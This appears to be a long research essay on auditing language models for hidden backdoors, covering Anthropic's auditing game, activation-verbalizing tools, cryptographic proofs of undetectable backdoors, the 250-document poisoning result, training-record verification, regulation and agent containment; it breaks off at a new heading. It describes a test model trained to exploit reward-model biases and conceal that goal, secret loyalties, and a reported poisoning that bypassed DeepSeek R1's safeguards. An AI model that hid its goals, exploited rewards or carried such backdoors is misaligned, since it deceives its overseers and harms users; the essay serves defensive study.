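### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known test of such methods is Anthropic's auditing game from March 2025, which three of four research teams won. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later version with AI agents as the auditors.

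The test model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to get high scores from its reward model, the program that rates answers during training. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, the model puts chocolate in recipes and asks users for tips. An auditor can notice these habits fairly easily, but succeeds only by discovering the goal behind them all.

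Some tools for reading internal activity had already helped auditors succeed, but according to Anthropic they worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in earlier research, AI auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the test model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. This is discouraging for the firm, which doesn't have its assistant's training data.

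Anthropic therefore tested whether its text tool could reveal the motive without the data. AI auditors won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with the tool and less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other tools for reading internal activity. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the tool to the response and found text describing the habit as a known reward-model bias.

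This is a clear improvement, but at least 85 per cent of the audits still failed. If the firm ran 20 independent audits with a 12 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one correct report would be 1 − 0.88<sup>20</sup>, or about 92 per cent. But about 18 of the reports would miss the motive, and the firm would have to work out which to believe.

Two choices also favoured the text tool. The team trained the tool starting from the test model, so its initial weights had already been trained on the invented documents. This advantage is fair, because an auditor with the weights could do the same. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internal activity. The team reasonably argued that the old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

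Searching the right part of the training data still helped auditors more than the tool did. Auditors with only the pre-training data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Those with all the data did worse because they tended to search data from the later training stages, where they expected the problem to be.

### How reliable are the descriptions?

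The texts contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the input itself. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the tool named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements were more often right if they described the general theme rather than specific details, or if they recurred at several points in the text. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false statements. Statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and there is no particular reason to assume they are more accurate.

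The tool in *Activation Oracles* has a similar weakness. Karvonen and colleagues say that it often guesses wrongly and gives an answer even when it has little information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built question-answering tools of the same kind and found that rewording a question could change the scores by about ten percentage points.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from the activations and then have a separate model answer questions about it, so that an auditor can inspect the reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) adds a short final round of training that rewards true statements and penalises false ones, which made checkable statements substantially more accurate. Applying the same rewards throughout training made the texts vague.

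A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations. A probe is probably the better choice when an auditor can state the question in advance and has examples, and it takes much less compute to run.

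*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses another common objection, that these tools may just rewrite the text the model is reading. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on facts about invented people and then giving them only a person's name. To answer a question such as what the person's favourite food was, the tool had to use what the model had learned. It was right about 14 per cent of the time for open-weight models, compared with about 5 per cent before the tool was trained. The tool therefore does more than rewrite the input, but not reliably.

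The texts are more useful for finding possible explanations than for confirming them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the tool's texts mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led researchers to suspect faulty training examples, which they then found. Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, but question-answering tools of this kind were one of the two best methods that used internal activity, and they beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 planted behaviours.

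The firm could also use these tools to compare versions of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts into words the difference in activations between an original model and a version fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The tool recovered the word for most of the fine-tuned models. The most informative activations came from the standard text before the user's message, so the auditor didn't need to find a revealing question. The method did less well on models trained to give harmful advice, where it beat a black-box baseline but not the best existing ways of comparing models.

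However, a secret-word model is always playing its game, so its secret may influence its activity even before the user has written anything, whereas a backdoor may have no influence until its trigger appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, even where other methods can detect it. If so, a text tool could accurately describe everything the firm's assistant does with an ordinary email without revealing the backdoor.

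## Is there a limit in principle to detection?

A detector that misses a backdoor today might find it as it improves. But cryptographers have proved that, if some widely believed mathematical assumptions hold, certain kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical detector could find, including detectors not yet invented. Nobody has proved or disproved this for language models trained in the ordinary way.

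### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves the central theorems. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to the application. Each application therefore has its own trigger, which only someone with the key can find.

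The definition of "undetectable" comes from cryptography. Honest training involves chance, so it produces a model *Z* from some distribution $P_n$, while the dishonest company's method produces one from another distribution, $Q_n$. The number *n* is a security parameter, which works rather like the length of a password. A detector *A* is a program that examines *Z* and outputs 1 if it flags the model. The two families of distributions are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient detector,

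$$\left| \Pr_{Z \sim P_n}[A(Z) = 1] - \Pr_{Z \sim Q_n}[A(Z) = 1] \right| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and negl(*n*) stands for a quantity that eventually falls below one divided by any fixed power of *n*.

The two probabilities are the detector's false-positive rate and its detection rate. A detector that caught 88 per cent of these backdoored models would also flag almost exactly 88 per cent of clean ones, and its ROC-AUC would be about 0.5. A program with unlimited time might do better, for example by trying every possible key.

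### One theorem for each kind of access

Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate results for auditors with black-box and white-box access:

| Auditor's access | Classifiers covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Those from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
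| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | A problem called sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in a regular grid of points with many dimensions, and the newest encryption standards rely on their difficulty. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that the other two problems are hard, but most of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions.

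According to the black-box theorem, an auditor who can only query the classifier cannot tell whether it has the backdoor. The construction also ensures that, even with the weights, no efficient program without the key can find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. The weights may still reveal that a backdoor exists, in which case an auditor could be sure of the backdoor but unable to produce an input that demonstrates it.

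The white-box theorem shows that the existence of the backdoor can be hidden as well. No efficient detector can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. This holds even if the company ran the agreed training method on the agreed data and controlled only the random numbers that the method uses.

That backdoor may not be worth having. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the version based on lattice problems, an outsider can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier even better than the company's do. The key to this undetectable backdoor therefore gives the company no special power.

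### The gap between the theorems and language models

The firm with the mail assistant has the weights, so the black-box theorem doesn't rule out detection. The white-box theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, where the first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. A language model has many layers, and ordinary training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Quanta Magazine (2023) also noted that the work achieved mathematical rigour by focusing on relatively simple models.

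The theorems also show only that some backdoors are undetectable. Scanners do find most of the backdoors in Microsoft's and NIST's test models.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to language models and to networks trained by any method, provided that the developer then obfuscates the networks. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but reveals very little about how it works. The theorem assumes one-way functions and a powerful form of obfuscation that cryptographers believe is possible. The extension to language models also assumes a suitable way of hiding messages in ordinary text.

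Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the firm's problem, but it compares a backdoored model with honest models that have also been obfuscated. Open-weight developers don't normally obfuscate their models, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the technique as far from practical. An auditor could reasonably refuse to approve an obfuscated model for that reason alone. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

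Bogdanov and colleagues need no obfuscation, and their theorem covers deep networks. It has three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input, the remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. If the first layer reduces *d* numbers to *m*, then the gap between any detector's detection rate and its false-positive rate is at most about

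$$\sqrt{m/d}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that reduced a million numbers to 100, this would be 0.01, or one percentage point. The limit applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power, which makes it stronger than the 2022 guarantee in that respect.

However, a language model learns its first layer, and nothing in ordinary training enforces the second condition. The backdoor also only lets the trainer find, for any input, a different one that the network treats as almost the same. That could be serious in a system that matches faces, but it is very different from making a mail assistant ask for passwords. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another recent result for already trained image classifiers, so the theory is moving towards realistic models.

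### A result that narrows the gap

Most researchers who study backdoors in language models plant them through training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what this method can hide. The theorem concerns the rule that determines which inputs are triggers, and assumes that information about the rule enters training only through the labels, meaning the response the model is trained to give to each example.

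If an attacker can teach a model the rule by training it on *m* labelled examples, a defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and get a model that follows the rule about as accurately. The attacker therefore can't use this procedure to plant a rule that would be too hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret. For the learnable rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. For the rule designed to be cryptographically hard, the attacker and the defender both stayed at chance.

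This helps someone investigating an attack more than an auditor working before one. The defender needs inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and Kaneko says explicitly that reconstructing a rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. If customers reported phishing letters from the mail assistant, the firm could start collecting examples from its logs, but until then it would probably have none. The theorem also doesn't cover a developer who changes the weights directly.

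### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could neutralise even an undetectable backdoor by comparing it to the way people wash their hands without checking for germs first.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers on a clock-like scale, where the count returns to zero after reaching a maximum. Suppose that it gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The *u* cancels out:

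$$(x + u) + (y - u) = x + y$$

All three steps are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61 per cent. If the user repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1 per cent. The method works without revealing which inputs were bad, because it replaces the input that might be a trigger with random inputs, which the program usually handles correctly.

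Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes small decision trees. Their only assumption about the suspect model is that it is accurate on average, which the defender can easily test. The security guarantee also depends on two assumptions about the task, that the correct answers have the required mathematical structure and that the inputs follow a known distribution.

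Even then, the defence can require a very accurate model to start with. In the basic linear version, getting every answer within a margin δ of the correct one requires a model that is usually within δ/(20*n*), where *n* is now the number of input values. With 100 values and a margin of 1, the model would usually have to be within 0.0005 of the correct answer.

Writing an email has no known structure of this kind. A customer's email has many good replies, and no formula combines replies to random emails into a reply to that one. The firm therefore can't use these methods, although the idea of removing a backdoor without detecting it may apply more widely. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) study malicious inputs rather than planted backdoors. They prove that detecting such inputs and neutralising them are equivalent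 for classification. They also give a generative task where a defender can neutralise such inputs but provably cannot detect them.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Monitoring a deployed model is easier than auditing it before deployment, because a monitor only has to judge the current input and doesn't have to search for a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this easier problem as a game.

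The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function *f* from a known class. The trigger, *x*\*, is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then replaces *f* with another function from the class, *f*\*, which gives a different answer at *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must determine which.

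A defender can draw random inputs, label them with the suspect function and learn a new function from them. Altered inputs that are rare enough to escape random testing will also be missing from most samples of a suitable size, so the new function will usually give the original answer at *x*\*. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger.

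With unlimited computing power, the best possible chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

VC is the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". A class with a VC dimension of one million is therefore defendable only if the attacker changes far fewer than one input in a million.

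For defenders with limited computing power, the defence works on any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It can also be much faster than learning, and for small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, it takes about as long as running the tree once. But if one-way functions and the same kind of obfuscation as before exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated example, but they find it more plausible that a trained model would be hard to understand in a looser sense.

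The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues say that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. A malicious developer would presumably choose it, so these results don't guarantee the firm a defence. In the circuit example, a defender who also had the secret used to build the function could easily find the trigger, which is a reason to keep records of how a model was made.

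### What an auditor can claim

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) shows why no detector can be guaranteed to find all poisoned training data. The result concerns a single detector that must work for every possible combination of clean and poisoned data, as long as the two differ substantially. If the number of possible training examples is unlimited, every detector has a case where it does no better than chance. This holds even for a detector that is given the whole training set and an exact description of clean data.

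When the number of possible examples is finite, such a detector needs an extremely large training set to work. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, suppose clean and poisoned data overlap by up to 10 per cent. By the paper's formula, an error rate of 5 per cent would then require a number of training examples more than 900 digits long.

Pichler and colleagues stress that this doesn't prevent detection in specific cases. A detector can succeed if it is built on an assumption about the attacker, such as the fixed reply that Microsoft's scanner looks for. They also found that almost all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rates reported.

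An auditor who finds a working trigger has proved that the model has a backdoor, but finding none does not prove that the model is clean. The evidence can support a narrower claim, such as that a scanner which finds most backdoors of a known kind found none in this model.

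## What can training records and release rules prevent?

Inspecting a finished model cannot prove that it has no backdoor, so an auditor might ask for evidence of how the developer made it. With a trustworthy record of the mail assistant's training, an auditor could read the examples that shaped its behaviour instead of guessing at triggers. Most records that developers publish today are much weaker. They help catch an outsider who tampers with an honest developer's model, but a dishonest developer can easily produce them for a model with a backdoor.

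### Signing the file

A digital signature shows that a file hasn't changed since a particular party signed it. The developer runs the model's files through a hash function, which reduces any amount of data to a short string. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The developer signs the string with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result:

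$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{secret}}, H(W)), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(W'), s)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, *W* the weights the developer signed, and *W*′ the weights the user downloaded. The check succeeds only if *W* and *W*′ are identical and the signer held the secret key.

Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a free tool for signing models, which it built with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer as part of the Open Source Security Foundation. IBM has used the tool to sign open-weight models in its Granite family. If the mail assistant's original developer had signed it, the firm could tell whether someone else had altered its copy. The British and American agencies tested Kimi K3 before its release. If they published the hash of the files they tested, anyone could check whether the released weights were the same.

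A signature lets users check that a model file hasn't changed since it was signed. It can't reveal a backdoor that was already there, whether a malicious developer planted it or an honest one unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Google says that signing lets each user trust the model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy", but that assumption fails when the developer is malicious. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a fine-tuner has to sign the new version, and users then have to trust the fine-tuner.

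A signature still constrains a malicious developer a little. Google's recommended method records each signature in a public log, which makes it harder for the developer to secretly send one customer a special version. If someone finds a backdoor years later, the signature is also good evidence of who published the model.

### Listing the ingredients

A bill of materials lists the components that went into a product. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on what a bill of materials for an AI system should include. The guidance lists 50 elements in seven groups. For each model, they include its producer, its hash and its lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from. For each dataset, they include its origin, how the developer collected and processed it, and a hash of the file.

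The lineage is probably the most useful part for the firm. If researchers found a backdoor in a well-known model, the firm could look up whether its mail assistant was derived from that model. Without a bill of materials, the firm might never learn that its assistant could be affected.

But the guidance lets a model's producer also write its bill of materials. The author's signature identifies who wrote the bill but doesn't show that it is accurate. Even an accurate bill would probably not reveal a backdoor, because it describes whole datasets. A few hundred poisoned documents among millions would change the dataset's hash, but an auditor would have no clean version to compare it with. The Working Group warns that a bill of materials is not enough to secure the supply chain.

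### Proving which data produced the weights

Some developers could keep a more detailed log that links the training data to the final weights. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a log in which any later change would be detectable. An auditor can check that the log is intact, but the paper acknowledges that this does not verify that the developer trained the model correctly. Researchers working on verifiable training are trying to develop ways to check this.

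*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) examines how a developer could convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

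A cheaper test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document *d* and weights *W*, the verifier calculates

$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d'}\left[ L(d', W) \right] - L(d, W)$$

where *L* is the loss and *d*′ ranges over texts the model has not trained on. *M* is usually highest at the checkpoint just after the model trained on *d*, and then it fades. If the peak is missing or in the wrong place, the developer's account of the training is probably false. Checks like this added as little as 1.3 per cent to the cost of the original training run.

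Choi and colleagues warn that any check that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a false training record that differs from the truth in only a few data points, which is a serious weakness for detecting backdoors. The test is also better at showing that the model trained on the declared data than at ruling out additional data.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address undeclared data more directly. Their software runs during training and records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step. The weights at the end of one step have to match those at the start of the next. The software also repeats a random sample of steps to check whether the declared data produces the recorded change. Liu and Sharma repeated 1 per cent of steps. If 250 steps each contained an undeclared document, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99<sup>250</sup>, or about 92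 per cent. Repeating 2 per cent of steps would raise that to more than 99 per cent. Their measured detection rates closely matched the theory. In the main tests, the software slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19, which many developers could probably accept.

However, the largest model Liu and Sharma tried had two billion parameters, and the developer runs the recording software on its own machines. The practical version relies on disguising part of that software so that the developer can't alter it or forge its output. They describe this as an engineering assumption, so their guarantee is weaker than a purely mathematical proof.

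The method is also less useful for an open-weight model whose developer keeps the training data secret. A user can check whether a particular text was in the training data, which would help catch a developer who trained on test questions. But the user could find a backdoor this way only if they already knew one of the documents used to train it into the model.

An auditor can also follow the training as it happens. In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) had an auditor repeat part of every training step, updating only the model's last layers, and compare the result with the developer's. Each check took about a third as long as the step. They tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and at least 10 per cent of the examples in each poisoned step were malicious. The method would suit a company worried about one of its own employees, but the company can't use it on a training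 run that has already ended.

Developers may be unwilling to show anyone their data. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses such proofs to certify properties of a finished model while hiding the weights and the data. But an auditor would have to specify the property, and nobody knows how to specify the absence of unknown backdoors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a two-stage scheme that looks more useful. The developer first commits to a dataset and proves that training on it produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for calculations on the secret data, which might include counting the emails that ask for a password.

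Even a perfect proof of training wouldn't show that the data was harmless. A developer could truthfully declare a dataset that contains poisoned examples, and the proof would still be valid, so someone also has to inspect the data.

### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) shows how little poisoned data an inspector might be looking for. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor simply made the model write gibberish when a trigger appeared.

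An attacker needed only 250 documents to poison models of every size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
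| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a model's text is close to random. An increase of 50 means noticeably worse text, and the trigger increased perplexity by more than 200 in every model trained on 250 or more poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the backdoor switched the model's language, and when the researchers added the backdoor during fine-tuning.

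The result is strong evidence about this kind of backdoor, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to make a mail assistant send password requests to chosen customers. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also says earlier work found that behaviours such as writing insecure code were harder to plant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

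### What this means for filtering

A developer who wants to keep poisoned data out has to reduce the number of poisoned documents, because even a tiny percentage of the training data can do harm. But a filter may not need to catch them all. In this experiment, removing 60 per cent of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, which was too few for the attack to work.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, are more pessimistic. They argue that training sets are so large, often trillions of tokens, that even an extraordinarily accurate filter would let through enough poisoned text to affect a model. They also know of no way to detect some kinds of deliberately disguised data. Their argument assumes an attacker who can get a lot of text into the training set. Anthropic points out that the main difficulty for attackers is getting any text included at all, and that defenders have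 an advantage because they can inspect the text after the attacker has chosen it.

False alarms matter less in filtering training data than in scanning models, because a developer can discard a suspicious document without finding out whether it was poisoned. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents, and a filter wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. The developer would lose about 260,000 documents, a small loss. But many real filters are much less precise. Casper and colleagues describe one that used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training but discarded many harmless documents.

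Searching for something specific is easier. Banerjee and Aarne suggest looking for examples that could teach a particular feared behaviour, since there may be relatively few kinds of catastrophic behaviour. In the mail assistant's fine-tuning data, an auditor could search for letters that request login details, and could plant known bad examples to check that the search works. Lamerton and Roger found their model's secret loyalty more easily by examining samples of its training data than by questioning it.

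These measures work best when the developer is honest. A malicious developer would control both the training data and the filter, so it would have to give the data to an independent party to check.

Banerjee and Aarne say that data poisoning has already happened outside the laboratory. They cite a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text reportedly let users bypass the model's safeguards. This is a closer precedent than most demonstrations because it involved a popular model. But their source is an article that the researcher co-wrote, and the behaviour mainly helps users avoid refusals, which they could remove from an open-weight model anyway. The example is decent evidence that public text can reach a widely used model, but it is not a confirmed case of someone using a backdoor to harm the model's users.

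### An auditor that reads the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so an AI agent can examine one in detail. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 a fine-tuning dataset and the model from before and after fine-tuning. The agent could read examples, question both versions of the model and run safety tests before rating the risk from 0 to 10.

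The researchers tried it on eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, with 20 audits of each. Every malicious dataset had passed the usual automated checks. These are some of the results:

| What the agent could use | Detection with no false positives | Detection with 1% false positives | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| The data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
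| The data, questions and tests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The agent did little better than chance when it could only question the models. It learned what to ask by reading the training data. In one audit of a backdoored model, it found the trigger in the training examples and then used it to confirm the behaviour.

In the main result, an agent with every tool detected 56.2 per cent of malicious cases with 1 per cent false positives. That false-positive rate comes from one wrong verdict in 100 audits, which covered only five models. Even if the audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5 per cent. Combining several audits may be more reliable. When another agent reviewed ten audits of the same model before giving a verdict, it caught 49.4 per cent of malicious cases without a false alarm, using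 only the data and questions.

Some of the false alarms were reasonable. For instance, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although nobody had intended this. Egler and colleagues assumed that the original model was harmless, so their agent would not find a backdoor that was there before fine-tuning. They designed the agent for companies that let customers fine-tune their models and therefore hold the customers' training data. A site that hosts open-weight models could use the same method only if people uploaded their training data.

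### What European law requires

The EU AI Act has the most detailed binding rules. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document their training and testing, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from the documentation and information duties if they publish the weights and details of the model's design and use, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. A model whose licence has commercial restrictions may not qualify. For example, Kimi K3's licence requires some companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

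There is no exemption for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would use

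$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, or about 7 per cent of the threshold. A small mail assistant would therefore probably escape the stricter rules.

These duties address hidden behaviour only indirectly. A summary of the training content would not list 250 documents, and adversarial testing may never include the trigger. The rules also mostly don't apply to people who modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner generally becomes responsible as the developer of a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

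The Act is more explicit about high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. Article 15 requires protection against data and model poisoning where appropriate. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) notes that the Act also requires detailed technical documentation, including where the training data came from, but not a bill of materials as such. An ordinary mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

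Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluation could include a search for backdoors, so this part of the Act is the most likely to catch them. But the Commission's experts would have the same imperfect tools as everyone else, and a withdrawal order would not delete copies already downloaded.

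### American proposals and the hosts' own checks

The United States has no comparable federal law. NIST, which includes CAISI, can publish testing guidelines but cannot make them binding, as Just Security explains. Such guidelines can still become compulsory in practice. NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information, for instance, began as guidance and are now a condition of defence contracts. CAISI has published several assessments of Chinese open-weight models, but it did not search for unknown triggers in its work on GLM-5.2.

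The article proposes standards that would cover backdoors and says that the presence of a backdoor can be measured. This is too optimistic, because researchers can measure only how often a detector finds backdoors they already know about. A buyer could easily mistake passing such a standard for proof that the model has no backdoors.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, none of which was law on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, after which no one can stop an open-weight model from spreading. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It has the best chance of uncovering a developer's own backdoor because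 the evaluators might be able to examine training data and logs. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. All three proposals target frontier AI, so they probably wouldn't cover a modified mail assistant released from an anonymous account.

The government could also restrict models by origin. Just Security describes an existing Commerce Department programme that could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models, as it stopped sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. Such a ban wouldn't require anyone to find a backdoor, but it would block a banned developer's harmless models along with any malicious ones, and it wouldn't stop backdoors in models from anywhere else.

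Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, scan mainly for familiar malware, so they don't detect behaviour hidden in the weights. Cloud companies may offer less assurance than their customers expect. Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but it now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and that customers are responsible for evaluating their safety. Just Security found no public claim by Amazon or Google that either had specifically tested a Chinese model.

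### Stricter checks and open research

The case for checking models before release is strong because nobody can recall published weights. Users would also bear most of the harm from a backdoor, while the developer decides how much to spend on preventing one. Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives alone are unlikely to produce good enough defences. Speed and cost need not be serious obstacles to government testing. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, and estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

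The main argument against release rules is that open models make much of this research possible. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Souly and colleagues ran some of their experiments on Pythia, a family of models with published training code and intermediate checkpoints. If every publisher had to pay for an audit, students and small research groups might stop releasing models that others could learn from. A malicious publisher could still release a model on a site the rules don't cover.

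Friedman and Leiserson support bills of materials but warn that there is still no agreed minimum for their contents. As a result, companies might spend too little on transparency, or pay to collect information that does very little to reduce risk. They criticise the G7 list for including open-ended items such as "security controls", and for being optional despite its title, "Minimum Elements".

The burden depends on the requirement. Signing a model and naming the model it was built from would take most publishers very little effort, so a host could reasonably require both, although this would mainly stop impostors. Letting an independent auditor read the training data would do much more to expose a malicious developer, but it could reveal trade secrets and would be expensive for a very large dataset. Such an audit makes most sense for widely used models and for fine-tuning data, which is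 small enough to inspect closely. Even without a law, the firm could make access to the fine-tuning data a condition of choosing a supplier.

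## What protects someone who runs a model that no audit can clear?

The firm may never learn whether its mail assistant has a backdoor, but it can limit what the assistant can do. A planted instruction to email a stranger does no harm if the assistant can't email strangers. The firm can set such limits without knowing the trigger or who planted the behaviour, and the limits also help against ordinary mistakes and hijacking.

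Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommend this approach for AI agents, which are systems that let a model act through tools such as email or a database. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to prioritise containing and reversing damage over efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

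### Giving the model less to misuse
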